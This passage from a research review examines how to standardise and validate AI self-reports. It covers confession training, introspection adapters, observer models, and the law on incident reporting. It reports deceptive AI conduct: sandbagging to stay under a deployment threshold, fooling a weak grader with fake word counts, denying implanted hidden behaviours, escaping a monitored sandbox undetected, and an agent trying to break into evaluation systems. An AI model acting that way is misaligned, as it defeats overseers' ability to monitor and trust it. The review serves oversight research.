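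The length and wording of a scale also affect models' answers. In pilot tests for *Measuring the Machine* (2026), models gave noisy and unstable answers on ten-point scales, so the researchers reduced those scales to two options. The models also favoured "somewhat important" over "moderately important" and avoided "rather important", regardless of meaning. Reading probabilities instead of text can misidentify a model's answer. *From Retrieval to Weights* (2026) cites evidence that the option with the highest first-token probability is often not the one the model goes on to write.

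### The accuracy cost of structured output

A form could also make a model worse at working out the answer. *Let Me Speak Freely?* (2024) started the debate by finding that strict formats such as JSON, a standard layout with named fields, hurt reasoning but could help with classification. The software company dottxt replied that the comparison was unfair, and Nguyen and colleagues now largely agree. They tested eleven open models and found that accuracy was as good or better when a format was enforced, as long as the prompt and expected format stayed the same.

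Lee and colleagues also attribute most of the loss to the prompt. Across six open models, asking for a format lowered accuracy by an average of 3.9 percentage points, and enforcing it lowered accuracy by another 1.6. Three of the four closed models lost little or nothing when asked for a format, but one of those three, GPT-5.4 nano, scored 15.9 points below its free-text accuracy when the software enforced the format. Almost all of that loss occurred in formats other than JSON.

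*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) found that asking for JSON made little difference, but enforcing it lowered Qwen3-8B's score by 1.2 points and Llama-3.1-8B's by 25.3. In *Token-Oriented Object Notation vs JSON* (2026), enforcement raised one weak model's score from 0% to 75% and lowered the much larger Hermes-4-405B's from 92.5% to 35%. But *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) found that enforcement changed accuracy by at most about three points in three Gemini and GPT models.

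The most worrying errors are wrong answers in the correct format. In *The Constraint Tax* (Ray, 2026), a small Qwen model turned meeting requests into calendar entries. It got 91.5% of the entries right when the format was only requested, but 48% when the format was enforced. Every entry followed the format in both cases, and nearly all the extra errors were wrong durations, such as 180 minutes instead of 30.

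This is probably consistent with the proof by Nguyen and colleagues, though it seems to contradict it. If every entry already fitted the schema when the model wrote freely, a filter that enforced only the schema would have had nothing to correct. The software must have changed something else, perhaps the spacing or the order of the fields. The proof covers only an ideal version of the software, so evaluators need to test the exact software they use.

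All these tasks have known answers, and nobody has measured the same loss for self-reports. If the loss varies as much for self-reports, a difference between a Llama report and a Qwen report could come from the software alone.

### Repairing the form

Adding a "none of these" code makes the correct answer available on the form. Model C would then choose it about 98% of the time, and the overseer would see a missing report instead of a zero. The form should have separate codes for "this state is absent", "my state isn't listed", "I can't tell" and "I decline to answer", because each calls for a different response.

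Such codes make denial visible but don't overcome it. Ferrara's form included "nothing" as an option, and Qwen2.5-32B chose it every time. Rewording the question until the model complies can make matters worse. In *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, a paraphrase hid one model's frequent refusals to answer the original question.

Evaluators should also record *Z*, the total probability the model assigns to the allowed answers, where token probabilities are available. In *Don't Ask*, the ten digits received 99.9% of the probability on average and never less than 72%, so the ratings weren't disguised refusals. A *Z* of 0.02 would show that the model gave a number only because the software allowed no other answer.

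A free-text field helps most if it comes before the code. Lee and colleagues recovered most of the lost accuracy by letting models answer freely and fill in the format in a second step. The drawback for self-reports is that the model reads its own text before choosing a code, so the code may only summarize that text, which another model could do equally well. *Measuring Self-Rating Bias in LLM-Generated Survey Data* (2026) removes the model's choice by matching its free text to the nearest of several written examples, one for each point on a scale. This avoids each model's habits with numbers, but it could favour models whose ordinary wording resembles the examples.

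Defining the points on the scale helps only a little. In *The Model as One Rater Among Several* (2026), eight models from seven developers rated political positions on a 21-point scale. Adding definitions reduced the average gap between two models from 2.43 to 2.12 points. The models judged the same outside facts, so definitions may help even less when each model describes itself.

Reversed items are easy to add and can detect careless use of a scale. Suppose the overseer also asks Model C how free of conflict it is, and it answers 0 to both questions. Its bias by the formula from Meyer and colleagues is −5, the largest possible, and the overseer can discard both ratings. But if Model C answers 0 and 10, its bias is 0 and its report of calm appears consistent, so reversed items can't expose a model that consistently denies conflict.

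Evaluators could go further by calibrating each model separately. *Rating the Raters* (2026) places language models on a common scale by having them rate online comments whose hatefulness people have already scored. For self-reports, evaluators could use steered states in place of the scored comments. They could then read Model A's 4 as "no conflict" and its 7 as "strong conflict". If Model C answered "5" 5% of the time in one state and 10% of the time in another, evaluators would need over 400 answers in each state to detect the difference reliably. If its answers didn't change between states, no number of answers would be enough.

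Some researchers consider full measurement invariance too strict a requirement. *GYROval* (2026) points out that a well-known index of human values fails the test across countries, and that its creator rejects the test. An overseer might likewise settle for tracking one model's ratings over time without comparing them with another's, but the ratings would still need to be grounded. Anyone can give a form to a closed model, but only someone with access to its activations can use steering to test or calibrate the answers.

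## What do models report when they are trained to use a set format?

A form can't recover information that a model leaves out, but developers can train the model to include it. Researchers have tried this with three designs, and in all three, models reported behaviour that they had previously denied or described vaguely. The evidence is much stronger for reports about what a model did than for reports about its internal states. Nobody has tested whether the format's terms would mean the same thing in reports from two model families trained on it.

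### Confessions

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a second output that a model writes after its main answer. A system message, which is an instruction from the developer rather than the user, asks for a confession with three parts:

- all the instructions, constraints and objectives, stated or implied, that the answer should have satisfied
- an analysis of whether the answer satisfied each one
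- any uncertainties, ambiguities or difficult judgement calls

OpenAI trains the confessions with reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many outputs and shifts towards those that earn a high reward. A separate grading model scores each confession on whether it is complete, accurate and covers uncertainties, and that score never affects the reward for the main answer. A model that cheated on a test therefore keeps the reward for passing and can earn another by admitting that it cheated.

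OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the model broke its instructions and then failed to confess in 4.4% of all its answers. If it had misbehaved in a quarter of them, for example, it would have failed to confess about 18% of its misbehaviour. OpenAI attributes almost all of these failures to confess to confusion, as when the instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't noticed its mistake.

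*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares a model's confessions from before and after a newer round of training. When the model had misbehaved, training made it more likely to list the behaviour as a failed objective and less likely to say it was unsure whether the behaviour had occurred. When the model had behaved well, training changed little, because most of the earlier confessions were already right. The shift from hedged to definite confessions could mean the model became more thorough rather than more honest. A clearer test would use situations in which the untrained model lies in its confessions.

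The confessions got worse on one test, in which the model reads that the developer won't deploy it if it scores above 50%. This gives it a motive for sandbagging. In most of the failed confessions, the model admitted submitting wrong answers but didn't say it had done so to stay under the threshold. None of the confession's three parts requires the model to state a motive, so the format may have contributed to the omission. An overseer reading these confessions would know that the answers were wrong but not that the model had failed on purpose.

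Barak and colleagues acknowledge more broadly that the rigid structure may miss "unknown-unknowns". A model could honestly answer every question on the form and still leave out a problem nobody had thought to ask about. The reasoning a model writes before its answer has no fixed form and can reveal such problems. A monitoring model often did worse when Barak and colleagues gave it the confession instead of this reasoning, though confessions helped in some tests. Many of these tests measured whether a hint or bias had influenced the answer, which the confession format doesn't cover.

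### Honest reports or acceptable reports?

A reward for reports might teach a model to write whatever the grader accepts. Barak and colleagues reply that honesty is usually the easier way to earn the reward, even if the grader is easy to fool. On a difficult programming task, a model might have a 10% chance of writing a correct solution and a 50% chance of tricking the tests, so cheating pays better. In the confession, it can either deny that it cheated or show how it did. Honesty pays better whenever

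P(grader accepts an honest confession) > P(grader accepts a lie)

If the grader accepts half of all lies, the model should still confess as long as the grader accepts honest confessions more than half the time. Honest confessions should be easy for the grader to recognize when the model cheated on purpose, because the model can point to the code that tricked the tests and the grader only has to check that code.

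To test this, they used a weak model to grade both the answers and the confessions. In one task, the user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The grader was bad at counting, and the model learned to fool it by writing "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences of other lengths. As training went on, the grader caught fewer violations in the letters, but the confessions became more accurate, and eventually the model admitted nearly all its violations.

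This is good evidence for reports about conduct that anyone can check. If a confession identifies a sentence of the wrong length, even a weak grader can verify the error. A grader can't verify a report of an internal state in this way. Suppose Model C, from the earlier example, has no internal conflict after a prompt that looks stressful. A grader that sees only the transcript might accept "tension" 80% of the time and "no conflict" 40% of the time. The false report would then earn more reward on average, so training would favour it. To reward honest reports about internal states, the grader would need evidence from the activations.

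The argument also assumes that confessing never has bad consequences for the model. That might not hold if a developer uses confessions to find bad behaviour and then trains the model not to behave that way. The model could learn to stop, but it could also learn to hide the behaviour better. For this reason, *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* recommends against using its observer's reports to train the assistant.

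Confession training could affect the main answers too, because it changes the weights that produce them. *Split Personality Training* (2026) avoids this by putting an honest persona in an adapter that stays off while the model writes its main answer. The paper also describes earlier work in which models trained to admit factual mistakes on simple questions went on to admit hidden objectives in adversarial tests.

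Such tests often use models that researchers have trained to lie. Cooney, Africa and Irving show in *Did you lie?* that these models often don't verifiably believe the opposite of what they say, which makes the test results hard to interpret. A model that never held the hidden belief can't confess to it, and its "admission" might just be another trained answer.

### Introspection adapters

Shenoy and colleagues could check reports for accuracy because they had implanted the behaviours themselves. They made 682 altered copies of Llama-3.3-70B in eight categories. To make one copy, they instructed Llama to add mistakes whenever a user asked it to fix spelling, then fine-tuned the copy on those answers so that it would do this without the instruction. They then paired each copy with a first-person description of its behaviour, such as "When asked to fix spelling, I introduce additional errors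 instead".

Next, they trained one adapter across many copies at once to minimize

loss = −average of log P(correct description | question, copy *i* + adapter)

Only the adapter changes during this training. A single memorized description would be wrong for nearly every copy, so the adapter has to make each copy describe its own behaviour. In a second stage, another model scored how well reports from held-back copies matched the behaviour implanted in each, and the researchers trained the adapter to make accurate reports more likely than inaccurate ones.

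The main test was AuditBench, a set of 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as subtly promoting Russia's geopolitical interests, and to deny having it. An AI agent investigated each model using one auditing tool and made ten guesses, succeeding if any was correct. It succeeded 59% of the time with the adapter, 53% with the next-best tool, and 44% with the best tool that uses a model's internals. The lead is modest, but the adapter evidently gets past some trained denials, which a form can't do. The adapter could also often reveal that someone had used disguised training data to weaken a model's safeguards.

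Another test used a model with 52 odd behaviours that all served the hidden aim of scoring well with the models that graded its answers in training. In response to 100 questions, it admitted 16 of these behaviours with the adapter and 2 without it, but it never stated the aim. Shenoy and colleagues had trained the adapter to report only one behaviour per model, so the training included no examples of explaining what several behaviours had in common.

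The adapter also produces many false reports, which tend to describe behaviours from its own training set. Shenoy and colleagues applied a version of it to two models that the UK AI Security Institute had built to sandbag. These models reported some kind of sandbagging in 33.0% of answers, compared with 15.8% for comparable models without that behaviour, so one such report only about doubles the odds that a model is sandbagging. The reports also usually got the details wrong. They tended to describe failing questions on some topic unless the prompt contained a password, which was how the sandbagging models in the adapter's training set behaved.

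The mix of training examples also affects how readily a model reports harm. Including copies with harmless behaviours in the training set cut the average rate of correct reports on AuditBench from 40.5% to 25.6%. Shenoy and colleagues suspect that these examples taught the adapter not to expect harmful behaviour. Two developers using different mixes could therefore get different reports from identical models.

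The biggest limitation for comparing model families is that each adapter works only on models derived from one base model. To cover Qwen as well as Llama, the researchers would have to build a new set of altered Qwen copies and train a new adapter. Models with an adapter are also better at reporting what fine-tuning has added than what was there before. In a small experiment with two behaviours, models described them in 22% and 26% of answers when fine-tuning had added them after the adapter's training, but in only 8% and 10% when the base model had them from the start. An overseer comparing Llama with Qwen would often be interested in differences that were already present in the base models.

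### Changes that nobody implanted

Fine-tuning often has side effects. A company that trains a model on ordinary customer-service dialogues may find that it now refuses fewer harmful requests. Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, trained adapters to report such changes. They downloaded 213 fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-14B and Gemma3-12B that other people had published, and tested each on 1,523 prompts in 13 safety categories. A judge model scored every answer from 1 to 5 for how far it complied with a harmful request. The change in a category was

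shift = average score of the fine-tuned model − average score of its base model

The researchers converted each shift into one of five labels. If the average score for cyberattack prompts rose from 1.5 to 1.8, for example, the shift was +0.3 and the label was "slightly riskier". They then trained adapters to answer questions about the shift with the right label.

They also designed a new version of the adapter, called a delta-aware adapter, which receives the base model's output and the change due to fine-tuning as separate inputs. A standard introspection adapter computes its contribution at each layer from the layer's input, without separate access to what fine-tuning changed.

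This table gives the accuracy for a three-way choice between "safer", "unchanged" and "riskier":

| Test | Always giving the most common label | Probe | Standard adapter | Delta-aware adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, new fine-tuned models | 64.6% | 66.4% | 71.6% | 72.6% |
| Gemma, new fine-tuned models | 53.7% | 50.9% | 52.7% | 60.6% |
| Qwen, new models and new categories | 48.4% | 45.0% | 47.0% | 56.3% |
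| Gemma, new models and new categories | 51.0% | 47.1% | 43.6% | 51.9% |

Without an adapter, the fine-tuned models scored 13–32%, below the 33% expected from guessing. The adapters clearly improved on that, but in the hardest test the better one beat always choosing the most common label by only 8 points for Qwen and 1 point for Gemma. When the models were familiar and only the categories were new, the probe did best on average. Yoshida and colleagues accept that introspection adapters have no clear practical advantage for classification. Unlike a probe, an adapter can write a description of what changed, and the descriptions were better with either adapter than without one.

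### An observer that shares the model's weights

The third design is the Qwen3.6-27B observer from *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight*. An overseer can question it at any point in a conversation, and the assistant never sees the questions or answers. The observer uses the same weights as the assistant and can draw on the activations that produced the assistant's answer.

The first training stage used about 50,000 examples, and Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote all the questions and answers. Half asked the observer to predict something about the assistant's answer, such as its opening words, from the user's prompt alone. For these, Haiku saw five sampled answers from the assistant and wrote questions whose correct answer fitted at least four of them. The other half asked about an answer the assistant had already given after being instructed, for example, to speak with Victorian formality.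 The observer saw the answer but not the instruction.

The second stage used reinforcement learning to teach the observer to reason before answering. In one task, it predicted how often the assistant would show some behaviour if the prompt were edited, and earned

reward = 1 − (*p* − *y*)²

where *p* is the predicted rate and *y* the measured rate. If the measured rate is 20%, a prediction of 30% earns 0.99 and a prediction of 90% earns 0.51. In the other task, the observer had to pick the description that fitted the assistant's answer, while the wrong options described other models' answers to the same prompt. General knowledge of AI assistants is less useful here because every option describes what a real assistant wrote. During both stages, extra training steps pulled the assistant's own answers back towards those of the original model.

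The researchers compared the methods on five tests. These covered giving in to a user's moral opinion, answering wrongly when a question came with a harmful purpose, cheating on coding tasks, falsely claiming to be human or to have run code, and shifting an estimate to benefit a cause.

| Method | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Observer | 0.907 |
| The same kind of training applied to the assistant itself | 0.877 |
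| General honesty training of the assistant | 0.864 |
| A more capable outside model reading the transcript | 0.828 |
| Activation oracle | 0.796 |
| Asking the untrained assistant | 0.776 |
| Two outside models trained on the observer's data | 0.684 and 0.647 |

The first stage alone reached an AUROC of 0.904, so reinforcement learning added almost nothing to the top score. It helped more when the observer reasoned before stating a probability, raising the AUROC from 0.719 to 0.823. That is still lower than the score without reasoning, perhaps because a single stated number is coarser than the token probabilities used for the main score.

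The researchers take the low scores of the two trained outside models as evidence that sharing the assistant's weights helps. (An appendix gives one of them a best score of 0.663 rather than 0.684, which makes little difference.) But this comparison probably overstates the benefit, because GLM-5.3, a more capable outside model, scored far higher than both without any training on the observer's data. On false claims about being human or running code, the trained outside models scored between 0.52 and 0.63. Lack of access to the assistant's weights can't explain those low scores, since GLM-5.3 scored 0.995 on the same claims from the transcript alone.

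The test of whether the assistant gives in to users is better evidence, because the transcript often shows no sign of the user's influence. In one example, a user asks whether someone was wrong not to tip for takeaway food, and adds an opinion. The observer judges whether the assistant would have answered differently without the opinion, and the researchers check by asking the assistant again. The observer's AUROC was 0.863, compared with 0.697 for GLM-5.3 on a smaller sample. All these results come from one model, and the coding test had only 40 items. On a separate test of predicting the assistant's next answer, the activation oracle outperformed the observer, 71% to 63%.

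### Does training change what a model knows or what it says?

There is evidence that training a model to report on itself can draw out information it already contains, and also that it can change the model's states or behaviour. If training only draws out information, a common format could reveal existing differences between models, but otherwise the reports may describe models that the training has altered.

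Even very small adapters work well. Shenoy and colleagues added a single trained vector at one layer of Qwen3-14B, which raised the rate of correct self-descriptions to 2.4 times its previous level. A rank-1 adapter at one layer achieved 69% of the full adapter's performance. Adapters this small could hardly contain descriptions of many different behaviours, so most of the information must already have been in the altered models. Shenoy and colleagues conclude that the adapter draws out latent knowledge.

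Training the observer seems to have changed more than that. In the test of giving in to users, the researchers compared two ways of detecting the behaviour in differently trained assistants:

| Assistant | AUROC when asked directly | AUROC of the activation oracle |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.754 | 0.638 |
| After honesty training | 0.849 | 0.639 |
| After observer training | 0.902 | 0.829 |

Honesty training made the assistant's answers more informative without making its activations easier to read. Observer training improved both, which suggests that it changed how the model represents its own behaviour. However, each assistant produced its own transcripts, so some of the improvement could have come from the new transcripts being easier to judge.

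The assistant's behaviour also changed, despite the steps meant to prevent this. Only 70% of the training labels for predictions and 34% of those for hidden traits still applied to new answers sampled after training. The second figure probably overstates the drift, because each hidden-trait label described one particular answer and might not have fitted a new answer from the original assistant either. But the new answers were also clearly shorter. The observer had therefore partly learned to describe the assistant's old behaviour, a problem that Blandfort and Pawar also found when they fine-tuned models to predict their own behaviour.

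None of this establishes that the trained reports reflect the model's state at the time. The observer learns only from outputs, and the researchers accept that it may just be modelling the assistant's behaviour. Barak and colleagues note that a confessing model has access to the activations behind its answer, but they hadn't yet tested whether it confesses more accurately about its own transcripts than about another model's. If it doesn't, its confessions are just careful readings of the transcript.

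Yoshida and colleagues provide the most direct evidence of grounding. They chose pairs of fine-tuned models, one that had become safer in some category and one that had become riskier, and gave both the same question. Just before one model wrote "safer" or "riskier", they replaced some of its activations with the other model's. At some late layers, this shifted its answer towards the other model's, so the report depended on activations that fine-tuning had changed. They used only pairs in which both models had answered correctly under all 50 wordings of the question, so the experiment explains how correct reports arise but doesn't measure how often they do.

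### Who chooses the words?

The training material largely determines the words a trained model uses to describe itself. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the list of 500 traits for Qwen's observer and every question and answer in the first stage. The choice of what to report about a Qwen model, and the wording, therefore came from an Anthropic model.

In one training example, the user demanded an answer in English with no capital letters. The assistant, under a hidden instruction to sound like a disappointed museum educator, complied but complained at length about the request. When asked whether the assistant had followed the formatting request, Haiku answered that it "did not fully comply" because of the tone. Many people would say it did comply, since the request was only about language and capitals. An observer trained on such answers learns Haiku's idea of compliance, and an overseer who reads "did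 not fully comply" might look for a formatting error that isn't there.

Some of the labels were wrong because Haiku wrote five questions and answers at a time, about five different responses, and sometimes mixed them up. In 15.2% of the examples about hidden traits, the training answer quoted text that was in neither the prompt nor the response it was about, but was in one of the other four responses. The researchers kept these examples, which could teach the observer to invent quotations.

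Yoshida and colleagues used fixed templates for the labels and had GPT-5.6 Luna write the longer reports. They told Luna to write in the first person, to state each finding as a fact about "my behavior", and never to mention the evidence behind it. Adapters trained on this text produce reports that sound like direct self-knowledge because Luna was told to write that way. Luna also graded the finished reports, so the scores may be biased toward its way of describing things.

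The grading can also hide a loss of detail. When Shenoy and colleagues measured how often models described their implanted behaviour, they told the judge to accept any report that named the right kind of behaviour. Under this rule, "I have issues with response length" counts as correct for a model that writes overlong answers, though it would also fit one whose answers are too short. A developer who trains towards this standard may get reports that are accurate but too vague to act on.

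### Would two families mean the same thing?

If Haiku wrote the training answers for both a Qwen observer and a Llama observer, their reports would probably sound alike, as Llama's and Gemma's writing did after Sun and colleagues fine-tuned both on the same dialogues. But the two observers could still use the same word differently. The Qwen observer might write "evasive" for any answer that leaves something out, and the Llama observer only for answers that avoid the question entirely. If each developer used its own model to write the training answers, the wording would differ too, because each observer would learn the writing style of the model that wrote its training answers instead of the style of the model it describes.

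The closest thing to a common format is the set of labels Yoshida and colleagues used for both Qwen and Gemma. In both families, "slightly riskier" meant that the average score rose by at least 0.08 but less than 0.60. This definition is much clearer than any given for "tension". It also refers to measured behaviour, so anyone can check a label by running the same prompts.

Even so, the labels don't allow a direct comparison between families, because they describe a change from each model's own base. In a made-up example, a Gemma model whose score fell from 3.0 to 2.3 would be "substantially safer" and a Qwen model that stayed at 1.2 would be "largely unchanged", but the Gemma model would still be riskier.

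A correct definition also doesn't ensure that the labels are equally accurate for both families. On new fine-tuned models in familiar categories, the delta-aware adapter chose the right one of five labels 69.6% of the time for Qwen and 57.3% for Gemma. Macro-F1, which weights rare and common labels equally, was 42.1 for Qwen and 19.5 for Gemma. Always giving the most common label would score about 15. Gemma's adapter barely distinguished the rarer labels, so its "substantially riskier" label is probably less informative than Qwen's. The difference is uncertain because the test used only about twenty new models across both families.

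Yoshida and colleagues didn't test the labels for measurement invariance, which would mean comparing how often a Qwen model and a Gemma model with the same measured shift give each label. None of the three designs includes such a test for internal states. The observer's tests wouldn't show whether the labels are invariant either, because they scored only choices from short lists of fixed answers, not the observer's free-form descriptions.

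## What would a shared reporting standard contain, and how would it be tested?

Current laws require developers to report risks, incidents and safety procedures, but not their models' self-descriptions. A standard for self-descriptions would need a record that keeps the model's own words next to the shared code, and a test of whether the code means the same thing for every model family.

### What the law requires

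California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, was the first US state law aimed specifically at frontier AI, the most advanced general-purpose models. It requires developers to publish governance frameworks and transparency reports, and it sets up a way to report critical safety incidents (Future of Privacy Forum, *California's SB 53*). New York has since amended its RAISE Act to align it with California's law, and the amendments take effect on 1 January 2027 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). The deadlines for incident reports still differ, with 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York (Future of Privacy Forum, 2026).

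The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a developer that releases a new frontier model to publish basic facts such as its release date, languages and intended uses. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, such as the risk of an incident that kills or seriously injures more than fifty people. The form for reporting a critical safety incident has four fields: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of the model.

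One kind of critical safety incident does involve something like a model's intentions, because the model must use "deceptive techniques" against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring. The incident counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. The act doesn't define deceptive techniques, so two developers could classify the same conduct differently. A coding assistant that claimed to have run tests it never ran would rarely qualify, because few such claims materially increase catastrophic risk.

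The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) describes critical safety incidents in the same terms and doesn't define deceptive techniques either. It also requires large developers to publish their risk summaries in a machine-readable format "to facilitate verification of model claims". These are a developer's claims about its model, not the model's self-reports. The act sets no shared categories either, so software could read two companies' summaries without being able to compare them. From 2028, independent auditors must check each year that large developers comply with the act's rules on frameworks and transparency reports. The auditors will see unredacted documents, but the act doesn't require them to test anything a model states.

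The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models goes further, although developers choose whether to sign it. Signatories must describe a model's propensities as well as its capabilities, including any propensity to produce misinformation or resist changes to the model's goals. Under the code, developers should also report changes that may weaken their safety measures, such as a model's written reasoning becoming harder to read. Evaluators should have adequate access to the model, including its activations where appropriate. The code therefore calls for some evidence about what happens inside a model, but it doesn't require developers to collect self-reports or check them.

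A model's self-report could still appear in the code's incident report, which includes an analysis of the outputs that led to the incident and the factors that contributed to them. A developer could ask the model why it acted as it did and list the answer as a factor. The report would have no field for marking that explanation as an untested hypothesis.

### Attempts at common fields

The European Commission published a template for these incident reports in November 2025, with fields that follow the code (Digital Policy Alert, *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*). METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) offers a similar template for company safety policies, with headings drawn mainly from the EU code and partly from SB 53. The Future of Life Institute (2025) compared the external testing of eight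 developers, including Anthropic and Alibaba Cloud, with the code's requirements. All three make developers' practices easier to compare, but none provides tested codes for self-reports.

System cards, the documents that developers publish with new models, come closer in content. They often include sections on alignment and on monitorability, which AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines as how well we can tell what a system is doing from its actions, outputs and other evidence. But each developer chooses its own tests and headings. Under New York and Illinois law, a system card counts as a transparency report if it contains the required items, so these laws give developers little reason to adopt a common format.

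Evaluators who work inside several companies can better apply one set of terms. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These groups publish independently within an agreed scope, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays. Since METR works with both companies, it could run the same test on Claude and GPT models if both let it use logs and activations for this purpose.

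### Visible reasoning is becoming weaker evidence

An evaluator who doubts a self-report can compare it with the reasoning the model wrote before answering, but this check is becoming less reliable. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make models monitorable are weakening. In the institute's technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they expected.

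凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, states that GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing down any working. Earlier models were limited to problems that would take about 6 minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI tested this only with explicit instructions and gives no figures for ordinary use.

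Another test examined whether models could escape from a simulated sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what they can do, while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the most weakly protected sandbox, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of the attempts it made, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs. A reporting standard has to specify what each rate is a percentage of, because counting the refusals changes the result from 45% to 16%.

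Written reasoning therefore shouldn't be the only outside evidence for a self-report. A model that can solve a 40-minute problem silently could presumably decide, without writing anything down, to claim that it ran a test when it hadn't. Brodsky (2026), in *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch*, reports research suggesting that monitoring can fail when a model's reasoning is the main clue. A log of the commands a model ran avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on the model's written reasoning.

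### An illustrative record

In this made-up example, a coding assistant called Model B claimed to have run a program's tests but never ran them:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model version | Model B 2.3 |
| Native wording | "I ran the full test suite and all 42 tests passed." |
| Answer to a follow-up question | "I should have said that I expected them to pass." |
| Shared code | Claimed an action that did not take place |
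| Outside evidence | Complete command log, with no test run in it |
| Confidence | 99% that the claim is false; no estimate of whether the model knew |
| Method | Free-text answers; two people chose the code without knowing the model |
| Invariance | Passed on version 2.2 against four other families; no result yet for 2.3 |
| Details the code misses | The model invented a specific number of tests |

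The code describes only what happened. "Lied about running tests" would add a claim about what the model knew, and the log isn't enough evidence for that claim. Model B might have confused a plan to run the tests with a memory of having run them. The follow-up answer doesn't settle the question, because the model could have produced it by rereading the transcript.

The record keeps the original wording so that later evaluators can recode it if the shared code proves poor. It also includes the method, because a free answer, a form, a trained confession and a verbalizer's description each lose different information. If developers provide a model's visible reasoning, the record should also note whether evaluators saw all of it or only a summary.

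This is an easy case, because a log can show that the claim is false. If Model B had reported "tension" instead, the outside evidence would have to come from its activations. If the developer hasn't shared them, the field would read "none", and the record shouldn't count towards any comparison between models.

### Testing the codes

To test a code, evaluators need cases where they already know the right answer. For false claims, they could give models from several families the same programming tasks with a broken test-running tool. Some models will report the fault and others will claim that the tests passed, and evaluators can use the log to identify the false claims. They should also give each model the same tasks with a working tool to count false alarms.

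Impossible tasks need careful containment. AISI describes a cyber evaluation that its staff had accidentally made impossible to solve. The model tried to cheat by getting into AISI's evaluation systems with code it ran on an external internet service. It did no damage but triggered a security alert.

To test reports of internal states, evaluators could use steering to add a state to some runs and leave others unchanged. They would also need runs where only the prompt suggests the state, since the models Singh and colleagues tested often confused an odd prompt with altered activations.

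Coders shouldn't know which model family wrote a report, because they may interpret the word "tension" differently in a report from Claude than in one from Llama. Removing the model's name isn't enough. Sun and colleagues had another model paraphrase answers, and a classifier could still identify the source of most of them. Evaluators can ask coders to guess the family. If they guess better than chance, evaluators can attach false family names to some reports and see whether the codes change.

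At least two coders should work independently. The usual measure of their agreement, Cohen's kappa, allows for agreement by chance:

*κ* = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two coders each give a rare code to 5% of reports and agree on 95% of all reports. By chance, they would agree on 0.05 × 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.5%. Kappa is then (0.95 − 0.905)/(1 − 0.905), or about 0.47, so the coders achieved less than half of the possible improvement over chance.

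Coders can also agree on the wrong code, so evaluators have to compare the codes with the known cases. For each family, they should publish how often the code misses a real case and how often it appears when there is none. AISI did something similar for a monitor that detects cheating. It revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms, then estimated how many cases the monitor missed by running it on examples of cheating that researchers had identified by hand. AISI treats the monitor's counts as lower bounds.

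An open field lets coders describe anything the shared codes leave out. If they need it for 3% of Model A's reports and 30% of Model C's, the codes probably fit Model A's vocabulary better than Model C's. Recurring entries are candidates for new codes.

Evaluators would have to repeat the test after each model update. The EU code already requires signatories to update their reports when further training materially changes a model's propensities, and such a change could also trigger a retest. A harder problem is that models sometimes behave differently when they are monitored, as 凤凰网科技 reports from AISI's findings. Error rates from staged cases may therefore not hold in real use, so evaluators should check them against a sample of real conversations with complete logs.

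### When is a comparison between two models justified?

A code can have few false alarms for both models and still rank them in the wrong order, as in this made-up example:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Reports that contain a false claim | 10% | 14% |
| False claims that receive the code | 90% | 60% |
| Other reports that receive the code | 1% | 1% |
| All reports that receive the code | 9.9% | 9.3% |

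Model B looks slightly more honest than Model A, although it makes false claims 40% more often. A direct comparison is justified only if both error rates are the same for the two models, within a margin that the evaluators set in advance. If the rates differ but the evaluators know them precisely, they can correct the counts instead:

true rate = (observed rate − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

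For Model B, this gives (0.0926 − 0.01)/(0.60 − 0.01) = 0.14, the correct figure.

Failing to find a difference between the error rates doesn't show that they are equal. If the code catches 90% of false claims in both families and the evaluators have only 50 known cases from each, their estimate of the difference will have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. They would need roughly 600 cases per family to have an 80% chance of showing that the detection rates are within five points of each other. This is the requirement for a single code, so testing a long list would take much more work.

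Even then, the result would apply only to that code and those model versions. For internal states, evaluators must also put two models into the same state, which is difficult because a fear vector of a given strength may affect Llama more than Qwen. Until researchers can match the level of a state across models independently, a state code can at most support comparisons between runs of one model version.

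### Should overseers standardize now?

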